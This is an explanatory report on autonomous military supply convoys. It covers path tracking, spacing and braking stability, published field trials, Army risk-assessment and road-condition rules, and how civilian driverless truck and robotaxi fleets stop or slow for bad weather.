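On a bend with a 100 m radius, a follower that steers straight at the leader from 30 m behind runs 4.6 m inside the leader's path, which could put it in the ditch on a narrow road. It does better if it records the leader's path and drives along it. *Constant Time-Delay Leader Following with Neural Networks and Invariant Extended Kalman Filters* (2026) explains that without a communication link between the vehicles, the follower has to reconstruct that path from the leader's relative position and its own motion.

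*Leader-follower function for autonomous military convoys* (Vasseur, Lecointe and colleagues, 2004) describes two kinds of follower built by French engineers. One tracked the vehicle ahead without any communication link, and the other could replay a transmitted path at any later time. Fog or dust can hide the vehicle ahead from the first kind, but does not stop the second from receiving a path by radio. Jamming can block the radio and satellite signals the second kind uses, but it does not block lidar.

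It therefore makes sense to combine shared satellite positions with camera and lidar tracking. *Sharing the Load* (2025) cites a convoy of two or three jeep-type vehicles that did this on gravel at about 30 km/h and kept spacing errors below 10 m.

Lidar positioning is less reliable in places with few landmarks. In *Distributed Optimal Control Framework for High-Speed Convoys* (2022), small remote-control trucks fitted with lidar and motion sensors had an average error of 0.3 m on a straight course and 1.1 m in a tunnel. With a simpler controller, the tunnel error was 10 m. The researchers also had to delete the lidar points from the trucks in front and behind, since these could distort the position estimate where there was little else to measure. An open snowfield might cause similar problems.

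### How closely followers have kept to the path

In 2015 the US Army presented its goals for convoys at a National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference. The slides, in NDIA's *What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015), call for followers to stay within 9 inches (23 cm) of the leader's path, at speeds of 3 to 55 mph (5 to 89 km/h) and with gaps of 10 to 150 m. The system also had to be able to work without satellite navigation. Measuring error from the leader's path is stricter than measuring it from the truck ahead, because small errors can add up along the convoy. If each of four followers strayed 23 cm to the same side of the truck in front, the last would be almost a metre off the leader's path.

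Earlier tests fell short of this. At Fort Bliss, New Mexico, in early 2003, Jaczkowski's follower drove a 15.9 km road circuit at 30 km/h, 50 m behind the leader, and strayed up to 45 cm from the leader's path. On a 3 km cross-country circuit at 19 km/h, it strayed up to 7 m. A truck 7 m off the path is on ground the leader has not tested, so it loses much of the benefit of having a leader.

The road-works truck had a stricter limit of 15 cm, and Hu and Tang judged its performance acceptable. But the path tests were run at 8 km/h on sites with little or no traffic. The published accounts of the later British, German and Australian trials give no path errors, so it is unclear whether any of those convoys could have met the 9-inch target at normal convoy speeds. A truck that met the target would also drive in the leader's ruts, which deepen with every pass.

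### Why a small braking error grows

To control its distance, each follower usually aims for a gap of

gap = d + h·v

where d is the distance it keeps when standing still, v is its speed and h is the time headway in seconds. With d at 5 m and h at 1 second, trucks travelling at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) keep 15 m apart.

Suppose the leader brakes lightly. The first follower responds a moment late, gets too close and has to brake harder than the leader did. The next truck then has to respond to that harder braking, and so on down the line. Engineers call a convoy string stable if the spacing error does not grow from one truck to the next:

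error of one truck / error of the truck ahead ≤ 1

This has to hold for slow changes of speed as well as sudden ones. If the ratio is 1.3, a 1 m error at the first follower becomes 2.2 m at the fourth. Johnson and colleagues described a goal of nine followers, and at the ninth the error is more than 8 m.

Whether errors grow depends mainly on the headway and on how quickly the trucks respond. For followers that rely on their own sensors, Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, derive the condition

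h > 2τ

where τ is the longest delay between the computer's command and the truck's response. If the brakes take half a second, the headway must exceed 1 second. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) finds the same factor of two for a related spacing rule.

A radio link allows shorter gaps because a follower can start braking before the gap has begun to shrink. Messages also take time, though. Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, use a condition that includes the message delay Δ:

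h ≥ 2(τ + Δ) / (1 + 2rk)

r is the number of trucks ahead whose messages the follower uses, and k is how strongly the follower responds to differences in acceleration. In the table, r is 1 and k is 0.5 when there is a radio, and d is 5 m throughout. The response time is assumed to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds on a slippery road, because the brakes release and reapply to stop the wheels from locking.

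| Road and link | Response delay | Message delay | Minimum headway | Gap at 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, instant radio | 0.5 s | 0 s | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Firm, slow radio | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 13 m |
| Firm, no radio | 0.5 s | none | 1.0 s | 15 m |
| Slippery, slow radio | 0.8 s | 0.3 s | 1.1 s | 16 m |
| Slippery, no radio | 0.8 s | none | 1.6 s | 21 m |

On the firm road, a message delay of half a second would bring the headway back to 1 second, and the radio would no longer help. These figures depend on the controller. For the same value of k, the controller designed by Ma and colleagues needs a headway of 0.67 seconds instead of 0.5, even with an instant radio.

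Dutta and colleagues tried their controller on four laboratory robots with a top speed of about 1 metre per second. The convoy stayed stable, but the spacing errors did not match those in the simulation. They suggested slipping wheels, sensor errors and radio delays as possible reasons. Lost and late messages also increased when more than three vehicles shared the network. A military radio may perform better than the laboratory's wireless network, but a link that works for two trucks still needs testing with five.

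Delays also vary from one message to the next. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) gives conditions under which errors do not grow on average when delays are random. Because this holds only on average, a convoy that meets these conditions could still bunch up dangerously after a few late messages in a row.

On good roads, computers control the gaps between vehicles well. TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, reports that automated trucks between Venlo and Rotterdam kept steadier gaps and speeds than human drivers did, with no near incidents in 20 test days.

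However, the formulas assume that a truck can brake as hard as its computer commands, which may not be possible on a patchy dirt road. Suppose the leader has reached firm gravel, where friction is 0.6, and makes an emergency stop from 36 km/h in 8.5 m. A follower still in slick mud, with a friction of 0.2 and a half-second delay, needs 30.5 m. To avoid a collision, the gap has to be at least 22 m, which is more than any gap in the table.

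Hu and Tang's rule for the road-works truck would also give too short a gap here. The rule adds 1.8 m to the truck's full stopping distance, because the gap was no more than 1.8 m too short in 95% of the readings. At 36 km/h that comes to 15 m, but the rule assumes no delay and the hardest braking in the emergency-stop tests. With realistic braking in the mud, it would give 27 m before adding any delay.

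### Close together in the dust, or far apart

Dust is another reason to leave a longer gap. On a dry dirt road, each truck raises a cloud that the next one drives into, and a dense cloud can register on lidar as a solid obstacle. At 30 km/h, a truck 50 m behind reaches the same spot 6 seconds later, and one 150 m behind takes 18 seconds. A crosswind of 2 metres per second carries the dust 12 m sideways in 6 seconds, enough to clear a narrow track. In still air, or with the wind blowing along the road, even 150 m may be too little. Powder snow causes the same problem. The 2015 targets don't cover dust, and armies do not appear to have published measurements of how spacing affects followers' sensors in dusty conditions.

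A close follower also has a poor view of the road. If the leader straddles a rock, a truck 10 m behind at 36 km/h reaches the rock one second after the leader uncovers it.

With longer gaps, hills and trees are more likely to interrupt the radio, and conditions along the path have more time to change before the next vehicle arrives. One German-American convoy of five vehicles stretched over 1,100 m. If each vehicle was about 10 m long, the average gap was about 260 m, well beyond the 150 m in the Army's targets. At 30 km/h, the last vehicle would pass any point more than two minutes after the first, by which time a person could have walked onto the road, though the ground would hardly have changed.

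Much longer delays are possible. At Fort Bliss, Jaczkowski's robot repeated a 15 km route six hours after the leader had driven it, and the programme was aiming for 24 hours. Such a delay is useful if a crewed vehicle can check that the route is passable in the morning and the supplies can follow in the afternoon. But a frozen clay road may thaw in the meantime, and a follower could then bog down even if it keeps exactly to the leader's path.

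Enemy fire is another reason to spread out. Five 10 m trucks with 10 m gaps occupy 90 m of road, so a single artillery salvo might hit them all. With 100 m gaps, they occupy 450 m. A gap based on time shrinks as the trucks slow down, so a convoy bunches up at fords and steep climbs, where an ambush is also more likely. The commander can prevent this by raising d, the standstill distance, to 50 m or more. The stability condition limits only h, so a larger d does not make braking errors grow.

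Restoring a gap also takes time. Jaczkowski's following vehicles could drive up to 20% faster than the vehicle ahead. At a convoy speed of 30 km/h, a truck that had fallen 100 m too far behind would need a minute and 600 m of road to catch up. In fog or on ice, the extra speed could leave it unable to stop in time for an obstacle.

### When the link drops, the leader sticks or a car cuts in

The Army's 2015 targets call for a safe, controlled stop when a follower loses contact with the leader. Hu and Tang's truck had two radios. If one failed, the truck was to carry on and warn the driver in front, and if both failed, it was to make an emergency stop. Stopping is sensible in road works, where a stopped truck still protects the crew, but in a war it would let an enemy with a jammer choose where the convoy stops.

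A follower can do better if it has another way to continue. It could use the breadcrumbs it has already received, which at a 100 m gap might get it out of a ford or off a bridge. It could also keep tracking the truck ahead, as the French follower did, as long as dust or fog doesn't hide it. An officer needs to know which fallback the trucks have and whether the day's weather would disable it.

If the leader gets stuck, the gap rule should stop the followers. Continuing along the recorded path would take them into the same mud, so a person has to find another route or appoint another leader. A team from Rheinmetall, a German maker of military trucks, did both at the 2024 European Land Robot Trial (ELROB). According to EDR Magazine's *Artificial intelligence in convoy* (2024), which carries the company's account, the organisers split up the convoy. The team then drove the following truck by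 remote control along a parallel path and made it the new leader. That manoeuvre would not be possible on a causeway with mud on both sides, because there would be no parallel path.

The organisers also put a car into the convoy, and the truck behind slowed down and drove round it. Hu and Tang expect their simpler system to fail when other vehicles cut in, so they want the lead driver to wait for longer gaps in traffic and avoid entering a junction near the end of a green light. Long columns make this harder, because five trucks with 100 m gaps take about 80 seconds to pass through a junction at 20 km/h. The Army's 2015 plan avoided the problem by assuming no civilian traffic nearby.

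That plan does cover a disabled truck. In its example, 27 soldiers escort nine cargo trucks split into three groups, each with a crewed leader and two followers. A bomb damages the first follower in one group. The leader drives clear, while the second follower loses its signal and stops. Soldiers in the six gun trucks secure the area, and the commander reassigns the undamaged follower to the next group. The soldiers then hitch the damaged truck to the last follower and tow it away.

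The drill requires people near the stranded vehicle and room for others to pass. If the third of five trucks bogs down on a one-lane track, the first two can still deliver their loads, but the last two can only reverse. Each extra truck carries more supplies but could also block the road, so it lowers the chance that the whole convoy arrives. With only two soldiers in the lead truck, there may be nobody free to guard the stranded vehicle while someone attaches a tow bar.

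### What the British, German and Australian trials tested

No published account of these trials describes a test in fog, heavy rain, snow or mud, but the trials do show what follower vehicles could do in other respects.

At Camp Grayling, Michigan, in November 2017, a British truck led two American trucks at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), according to the UK government's *US and UK Armies lead the way in world-first for robotic vehicles*. *The CAN Bus* (2019) describes a crisp day and a convoy with no human operators, though safety drivers monitored the vehicles. The U.S. Army's *US UK coordinate autonomous last mile resupply* reports that the convoy had grown to six vehicles of three types by 2019. In some runs the lead vehicle drove itself between waypoints, and the followers used only their own sensors and data from the vehicles ahead, according to the UK government's *Coalition Autonomous Systems*.

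That mix of vehicles makes the convoy useful evidence, because trucks that brake differently are harder to keep at a steady distance. A British official said the partners had learned a lot about reliability, but the two governments' accounts of the 2019 convoy give no distances, failures or weather.

Germany's Interoperable Robotic Convoy (InterRoC) project tested German and American trucks for two weeks at Grafenwöhr in Bavaria in autumn 2022, using the convoy that stretched over 1,100 m. EDR Magazine's *InterRoC research project* (2022), another company account, reports 1,051 km of autonomous driving with five vehicles. If that is the total for all five, each drove about 210 km. A backup driver sat in each following truck, and the convoy drove for more than 75 minutes without anyone intervening. The account calls the tests a complete success but omits how often the drivers had to take over.

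The convoy also climbed a 40% slope. Even with every wheel driven, that requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, so the surface cannot have been slick mud or ice.

Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, reported less favorable results in a later study, *Cooperative & Highly Automated Convoy Driving*. It tested two InterRoC trucks over about 5 km with soldiers aboard. In interviews, the soldiers said that technical problems had made their tasks harder. The institute lists road surface and condition among the factors that further tests could examine.

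At ELROB in June 2024, two Rheinmetall trucks with a different autonomy kit attempted a 6 km course with eleven obstacles, mostly without satellite navigation because of dense foliage. The company says they solved every task. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Seventeen international teams deliver impressive performance in the European Land Robot Trial* (2024) gives the organisers' view that the convoy task was extremely hard but that one team showed it was possible. The result is good evidence that one truck can follow another under trees and through radio interference. It doesn't test string stability, because an error can't grow from one follower to the next when there is only one follower.

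The German military has since commissioned Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck to continue the project. Chomsky reports in *Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck to develop autonomous convoy technology* that the work will also cover how to certify such vehicles. Certification would be a natural point to require tests in bad weather.

Australia began its trials on closed ground, where a five-vehicle convoy completed two weeks of road trials in 2021 at the Monegeetta proving ground in Victoria, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Autonomous truck project passes major milestone* (2021). *Autonomous leader follower convoy being developed for defence* (2022), from the National Transport Research Organisation (NTRO), describes how the developers also worked with a remotely driven lead vehicle. NTRO helped prepare the trucks for public roads, work that included a drive round the Bathurst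 motor-racing circuit.

On June 6, 2023, four autonomous trucks followed a crewed leader through highway traffic between Mangalore airfield and the Puckapunyal army base. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) quotes a colonel who said the trucks performed well, and NTRO's *Autonomous Army convoy hits the highway* (2023) adds that they ran under a state permit for automated driving. Neither gives the speed, the number of interventions or the weather. With five trucks and a soldier in front, this convoy closely resembles the one waiting to leave in the fog. But a highway is sealed and has room to pass a stopped truck, whereas the other convoy's road is wet dirt and may not have that room.

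## How do armies decide whether a crewed convoy may leave?

If soldiers were driving the five trucks, the officer would already have rules to follow. The US Army has a standard procedure for weighing danger against need, and its bases use colour codes to restrict driving in bad weather. Unmanned convoys will probably have to fit into both systems, which rely on drivers more than is apparent from the forms.

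### Five steps and a matrix

The U.S. Army's current manual, *Risk Management* (2021), sets out five steps. Leaders identify the hazards; rate them; choose precautions and decide whether to accept the remaining risk; put the precautions in place; and check that they work. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a wet road that makes a truck skid into a tree. If there is time, planners record all this on a standard form. Otherwise, a leader can do it mentally.

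Each hazard gets two ratings. One is probability, which has five levels from "frequent" to "unlikely". "Frequent" means roughly one harmful event in 500 exposures, and "likely" means about one in 1,000. The other three levels have only verbal definitions. "Seldom", for example, usually means that several things must go wrong at once.

Severity ranges from catastrophic to negligible. Catastrophic includes a death, the loss of major equipment or complete mission failure, while negligible covers first aid and minor damage. The matrix combines the severity and probability ratings into a level of risk.

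| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Planners then choose precautions and rate each hazard again. This second rating, called the residual risk, applies only if soldiers carry out the precautions.

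One of the manual's examples is a 20 km march by an armoured company after four days of rain, on unimproved roads with sharp curves and steep embankments. The planners list poor traction, limited visibility, narrow roads and tired troops among the hazards. Suppose the five trucks, with two soldiers in each cab, had to take a road like that at night. An officer might fill in the form like this:

| Hazard | First rating | Precaution | Residual rating |
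|---|---|---|---|
| Truck slides off a bend and overturns | Likely, catastrophic: extremely high | 20 km/h limit, seat belts, loads packed low | Seldom, critical: medium |
| Truck hits the one ahead | Likely, critical: high | 50 m gaps, brake check before departure | Seldom, critical: medium |
| Tired driver leaves the road | Occasional, catastrophic: high | Sleep beforehand, second driver in each cab | Unlikely, catastrophic: medium |
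| Truck bogs down | Likely, moderate: medium | Recovery vehicle at the rear | Likely, negligible: low |
| Stream floods the ford | Occasional, catastrophic: high | Lead crew checks a depth marker and turns back if the water is too high | Unlikely, catastrophic: medium |

A mission's overall risk must be rated at least as high as its worst hazard, so this run is at least medium. It may be higher, because several medium risks can add up. If each of the four medium hazards had a 2% chance of causing an accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident would be about 8%. The manual gives no formula for combining risks and leaves the overall rating to the commander's judgement.

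### Who may accept the risk

The risk acceptance authority is the officer entitled to accept a given level of risk. A senior commander sets the risk tolerance, which is the highest level that subordinates may accept. If precautions can't bring the risk down to that level, the decision goes up to the next commander. For example, if the tolerance is medium, a captain who rates the night run as medium risk can send it, but one who rates it as high must ask the next commander. The commander also has to judge that the benefit outweighs the possible loss, and may take a high risk for a good enough reason.

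The manual leaves it to regulations and local policy to match each level of risk to a rank. *Military Vehicles* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example from the Marine Corps. A junior officer may be able to approve one to four vehicles on paved roads within a base, while a convoy lasting several days and covering more than 100 miles may need approval from the unit's commanding officer or second-in-command.

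### Colour codes for roads

Army bases also classify road conditions as green, amber, red or black. These are the thresholds and permissions that the U.S. Army publishes for its Stuttgart garrison in Germany, with snow depths converted from inches:

| Code | Road surface | Ice | Snow depth | Visibility | Temperature | Who may send a unit's vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Dry | None | None | Over 50 m | Above 2°C | No restriction |
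| Amber | Wet | Patches of black ice | Under 10 cm | 20–50 m | −1 to 2°C | Captain or above |
| Red | Flooded | Sheet ice | 10–20 cm | 15–20 m | −12 to −1°C | Battalion-level commander, for essential missions |
| Black | Heavily flooded | Extreme sheet ice | Over 20 cm | Under 15 m | Below −12°C | Brigade-level commander, for emergency vehicles |

Under codes red and black, someone must also complete a risk assessment before the vehicle leaves. Certain conditions alone are enough to trigger a code. *TMP Dispatch Terminology* attributes the same thresholds to a regulation for US forces in Europe, which the Army reissued as *Prevention of Motor-Vehicle Accidents* (Army in Europe, 2020).

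If fog cut visibility on the dirt road to 40 m, the rating under these rules would be amber and a captain could send the trucks. At 18 m the rating would be red, and a battalion commander, usually a lieutenant colonel, would have to approve the run as essential. That should be easy to justify if soldiers at the front are short of ammunition.

Other American bases set different limits. In Korea, U.S. Army rules already restrict military vehicles on highways to essential business at amber. At red, a lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, may authorise business that can't wait. At black, a commander ranked colonel or higher must personally approve even emergency vehicles.

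The U.S. Army's *Road Condition Ratings* for Fort Drum, in snowy northern New York, recommend tyre chains when roads are rated red and require them at black on vehicles authorised to use them. At black, the only traffic allowed is emergency and service vehicles and "other operations in support of national defense", an exception broad enough to cover much of what an army does.

The same colour can also mean different levels of risk. A 2019 chart from Fort Drum labels amber as low risk, red as medium and black as high. In the Army's 2021 manual, amber means medium, red means high and black means extremely high. An officer who hears that a run is "red" needs to ask which scale applies.

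Most of these codes rest on things people can measure, so an officer in a hurry can't easily claim that 15 m visibility is 50 m. But they describe roads for ordinary driving and leave out soil strength. A clay road that can no longer carry five trucks may still be rated "wet", which is amber. A firmly frozen dirt road at −5°C falls in the red temperature band, although it may be the best driving surface that week.

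The visibility limits are also based on human eyesight. The lidar that Bijelic and colleagues tested reached only about 25 m once visibility dropped below 50 m, so a truck that relied on it might not detect obstacles in time to stop while the code was still amber. Even human drivers have to judge a safe speed for themselves. On dry pavement, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has to stay below about 64 km/h to stop within 50 m. When visibility is just above 50 m, the road can still be green, with normal speed limits, and the driver is expected to slow down without being told.

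### The flood at Fort Hood

On June 2, 2016, after days of heavy rain in central Texas, floodwater at Owl Creek overturned an Army truck carrying twelve people during a training exercise at Fort Hood. Eight soldiers and a West Point cadet died, and three soldiers survived. Base officials said afterwards that they had been closing roads as the water rose, and that the stretch where the truck overturned had not flooded in earlier storms.

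Both details show a weakness in the procedure. The Army asks planners to estimate probability partly from what has happened in similar situations, so a road with no record of flooding would naturally be rated unlikely to flood, even in rain unlike any on record. Road closures work only if they are made before the trucks arrive; otherwise, the last safeguard is the judgement of the people in the cab.

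A flooded crossing is difficult to judge because the speed of the current matters as well as the depth. A crew whose truck has crossed plenty of deep water may be overconfident.

A sample order in the Army's manual shows how the same problem could enter a plan. The company briefs its soldiers at 10 a.m. and rates the accident risk as low because conditions at a river ford are "optimal", but the first platoon isn't due to cross until 6.30 p.m. The rating may still hold in dry weather, but heavy rain upstream could make it dangerously out of date. The Army tells leaders to keep reassessing risk, but the rating in the order stays the same unless someone updates it.

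### What ten years of accidents looked like

The Fort Hood deaths fall within the period GAO reviewed, fiscal years 2010 to 2019. In those ten years, the Army and Marine Corps recorded 3,753 noncombat accidents involving tactical vehicles such as trucks, Humvees and tanks, and 123 service members died in them. The Army accounted for 3,091 of the accidents and 101 of the deaths. The nine people who died at Owl Creek would make up about one in eleven of the Army's deaths.

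Rollovers accounted for almost a quarter of all the accidents but 63% of the fatal ones. The number of rollovers fell from 131 in 2010 to 64 in 2019. According to New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024), accidents of all kinds killed more American troops than hostile action did in every year from 2012 to 2022.

In their records, the services blamed driver error, complacency, poor supervision and lack of training far more often than weather or mechanical faults. GAO also read the Army's explanations of 51 of its most serious accidents. Investigators cited poor supervision or leadership in 76% of them, inexperience or lack of training in 73%, and poor risk management, planning or briefing in 61%. The sample is incomplete because the Army could not supply explanations for another 22 accidents GAO asked about.

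Weather may matter more than accident counts suggest. Where the Marine Corps recorded visibility, 88% of its serious accidents happened in full visibility, and GAO took figures like this as a sign that human factors matter more than the environment. But most driving also happens in full visibility, so the percentage doesn't measure how dangerous fog is. If only 5% of driving took place in poor visibility, the other 12% of accidents would make it about 2.6 times as risky as driving in full visibility. The figure also covers just 33 accidents, only about four of them in poor visibility. And accidents attributed to "poor risk management" can include those in which a leader sent people out in bad weather without a good plan.

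GAO made nine recommendations. Its follow-up page, which draws on the services' plans and actions up to spring 2025, lists four as complete and five as open. In May 2025 the Army changed its driving regulation to specify the duties of the vehicle commander, who is usually the most senior person riding with the driver. These duties include making sure the driver keeps to the speed limit and checking for people and hazards around the vehicle before it moves. The Marine Corps now requires a standard risk assessment tool. Neither service had finished developing a training programme with measurable standards for driving in varied conditions, which is the work most directly relevant to bad roads.

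### How good is the matrix?

Sorting every danger into 20 boxes puts some very different dangers together. "Catastrophic", for example, covers both one death and nine. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one soldier and another has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing nine. If a planner calls the first "seldom" and the second "unlikely", the first is a high risk and the second a medium one. The second would kill 4.5 times as many people on average, but a more junior officer could approve it.

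The few numbers in the definitions don't help much either, because the manual doesn't specify what counts as one exposure. "Likely" means about one accident in 200 five-truck convoys if each truck's trip is an exposure, but one in 1,000 if the whole convoy counts once.

Severity is also open to interpretation. A U.S. Army article about the matrix uses the example of a soldier driving home for the holidays. It rates a crash as "seldom" and "critical", which makes the risk medium. But a crash can kill, and the manual defines a death as catastrophic, so another officer could reasonably rate the same trip as high risk.

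Zimmerman, an Army major, calls the ratings subjective in Fort Leonard Wood's *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process is Broken* (2024), but his main complaint is that staffs don't build risk into their planning. He thinks the tools themselves are worth keeping.

A bigger problem is that the rating determines who has to approve the run. An officer who wants to leave soon has a reason to write "unlikely" instead of "seldom", because the lower rating may avoid a call to headquarters. Personnel told GAO about ratings set deliberately low to get approval from a lower level, and about old assessments reused without updating the vehicle or terrain details. People in four of the nine Army brigades GAO interviewed doubted that their units could use the process effectively, partly because they lacked time. The interviews weren't a representative sample, so they don't show how common these practices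 are.

More paperwork may not help. One Marine Corps driver told GAO that the repetition "takes away the value in each individual step". When a form asks about thirty hazards, a reader can miss the flooded ford listed on the second page.

There is still a good case for keeping the matrix. It needs no data, works in a few minutes, and gives a captain and a colonel the same words for a danger. It also makes someone write down that the ford might flood, and it sends the worst cases to a person who is less caught up in the rush to leave. Replacing the words with probabilities would require accident rates that the services mostly don't have. Officials told GAO that minor accidents probably go unreported and that the Army's mileage figures are inexact, so a reliable rate per kilometre on wet dirt roads is out of reach for now. (Numerical limits may be more practical for unmanned trucks, which can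 log every trip.)

The matrix seems useful as a checklist and as a rule for when to ask a superior, but weak as a measurement. It would be stronger with a few fixed limits, such as a water level above which no truck may enter a ford.

### Where the procedure needs a driver

If the trucks had no crew, the officer could drop some lines from the form, such as those on sleep and seat belts. But the overall risk might fall less than expected, because losing major equipment or failing the mission also counts as catastrophic. If the officer judged that an overturned empty truck could be repaired and rated the loss as "critical", the risk from a likely rollover would fall only from extremely high to high.

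The ford's risk rating is more troubling. It fell from high to medium because the lead crew would check the marker and turn back if necessary. In leader-follower driving, a soldier in the first truck can still do that. A remote driver could too, if the camera shows the marker clearly and the link holds. A truck following waypoints would need a water gauge or sensor, a limit set in advance and somewhere to turn round. Without those, the rating should go back to high.

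Crewed convoys also depend on people to notice hazards along the way. Under the Army's manual, an individual's most significant duty is to be observant and report hazards or changes in risk. Under the Stuttgart rules, drivers who enter an area with red or black conditions are to contact their superiors and consider whether to go on. GAO found that units also rely on ground guides, people who stand outside a vehicle and direct the driver past hazards. An unmanned truck can send back its wheel slip and sensor readings, but someone has to decide beforehand which readings count as a changed risk and who can then stop the convoy.

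The accident record needs similar care because it comes from crewed trucks. It includes accidents caused by tired or careless drivers and leaves out those that alert drivers prevented. Software should cause fewer accidents like the ones in the record, but it may cause some that an alert driver would have prevented. An officer who uses the old record to rate accidents as "seldom" for the new trucks is assuming that these two changes cancel out, and no army has yet published figures to support that.

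## When do civilian driverless fleets stop for the weather?

Some companies already run vehicles with nobody aboard, so they rely on written limits, forecasts, sensor checks and remote staff who can halt one vehicle or the whole fleet. Aurora hauls freight on highways in the American Southwest, Kodiak supplies the software for trucks that carry sand to oil wells in West Texas, and Waymo runs robotaxis in cities. All three slow down or stop in bad weather, but none appears to publish its limits as numbers, such as a minimum visibility in metres or a maximum rainfall per hour. An army therefore can't copy them into a table like the Stuttgart colour codes. It can learn more from how the companies apply their limits each day, and from cases where that went wrong.

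### From operating limits to a daily decision

Aurora has described its procedure in the most detail. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the software blocks self-driving outside set limits on place, road type, speed and weather. The same limits prevent a truck from planning a route over an excluded road. When one truck comes across a closed lane, Aurora can correct the map for all the others.

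Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) describes how the company worked with customers to schedule hauls for clear weather. Once a truck is on the road, the software continually estimates the range and quality of each sensor's signal. If a lens is dirty, nozzles clean it with air and washer fluid. If the signal is still too poor for normal driving, the truck slows down. In severe conditions, it alerts remote staff, looks for a safe place to pull over and waits for the storm to pass. A remote specialist may review the situation, but the truck often begins its safe stop as it asks for help.

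Loosening the limits takes longer than tightening them. Waymo tightened its limits across a whole fleet within a day after a flood in 2026. But when it expanded them in California, it also had to ask the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

### Aurora: fair weather first

Aurora began driverless hauls in Texas in spring 2025 and added difficult conditions in stages. Shortly before the launch, it said it planned to extend its operating limits to harsh weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Aurora Plans for Self-Driving Trucks in Harsh Weather in Texas* (2025). It added night driving in July. By October it had tested its trucks in dust storms, which are common on its new 600-mile (970 km) route from Fort Worth to El Paso. In thick dust a truck slows down, and if its sensors lose too much range, it pulls over or leaves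 the highway. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) adds that the combined sensors reach twice as far through dense dust as cameras do, but doesn't give either distance.

The software release of early 2026 added driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that bad weather of all types "constrained" driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time during 2025. Aurora doesn't define "constrained", which could cover delayed or slower trips as well as cancelled ones.

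A truck needs acceptable weather along its whole route, so the 40% figure doesn't necessarily mean that Texas has bad weather 40% of the time. Suppose a four-hour haul has an independent 12% chance each hour of weather outside the limits. The chance of four acceptable hours is 0.88⁴, or about 60%, so weather would interfere with about 40% of hauls. Real storms last longer than an hour and cover several stretches of road at once, so the hours aren't truly independent. But a long route will generally lose more departures than a short one in the same region.

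By January 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered more than 250,000 driverless miles (400,000 km) without a collision that the company attributed to its software. They drove most of that distance before the release that allowed rain, fog and heavy wind, so the record provides little evidence of how safe they are in those conditions. The trucks also still carried an observer, at a partner's request. Aurora does not appear to have published how much of the lost 40% the new software has recovered, and its list of validated weather doesn't include snow or ice.

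### Kodiak: rough roads at low speed

Kodiak's trucks drive on roads more like the one in front of the five army trucks. Atlas Energy Solutions, a sand supplier, has run them without drivers since December 2024 on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a 21-mile (34 km) route and quotes an Atlas executive as saying that traffic on such roads averages less than 20 mph (32 km/h). Atlas had 28 of the trucks at the end of March 2026 and planned to have 100 by mid-2027, according to IMPO's *Atlas Energy to Quadruple Its Frac Sand-Hauling Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026).

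Kodiak's *America needs autonomous trucks. Here's why* describes the work as "rain-or-shine" and round the clock. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, was more careful when a reporter asked about dust storms, sudden floods, crosswinds and fog. He said that if conditions aren't safe, the truck "slows down and safely pulls over" (Fox News, *Kodiak bringing safety to long-haul trucking, VP says*). Both statements can be true if such stops are rare, but Kodiak does not appear to publish how often they happen or how long they last.

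Low speed probably explains much of the difference from Aurora. A truck travelling at 75 mph (121 km/h), the top of Aurora's range, needs about 160 m to stop on wet pavement, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a half-second delay. At 20 mph it needs about 18 m, even on slick mud with a coefficient of 0.3. Fog that rules out a highway run may therefore leave enough visibility for an oilfield run. Driving slowly doesn't make the soil any stronger, though, and the Permian Basin is dry, so the trucks' record there is weak evidence of how they would perform on a clay road after a wet week.

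Kodiak also shares the dispatch decision with its customer. Atlas directs the trucks with its own transport software, according to EVMagz, while Kodiak's software can stop a truck on the way. Neither company appears to have said who cancels a run when the forecast is bad. An army that bought trucks from one firm and planning software from another would have to decide this in advance, or each side might assume the other was monitoring the weather.

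### Waymo and standing water

Waymo's reported weather problems have mostly involved water on the road. The company monitors forecasts, official alerts and live weather, and its cars can drive in heavy rain, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo may pause service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible. It launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing in snow in late November.

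On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The sensors worked, and the software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but it wrongly let the car drive on at a lower speed. The flood swept the car into a creek.

Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all with the same fault, according to the notice it filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Any car in the fleet might have driven on into a flood, whereas one human driver's misjudgement doesn't spread to every other driver. But the shared system also let Waymo act on all the cars at once. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and four days later its safety board decided on a formal recall. When Waymo filed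 the notice on May 6, it was still working on a permanent fix.

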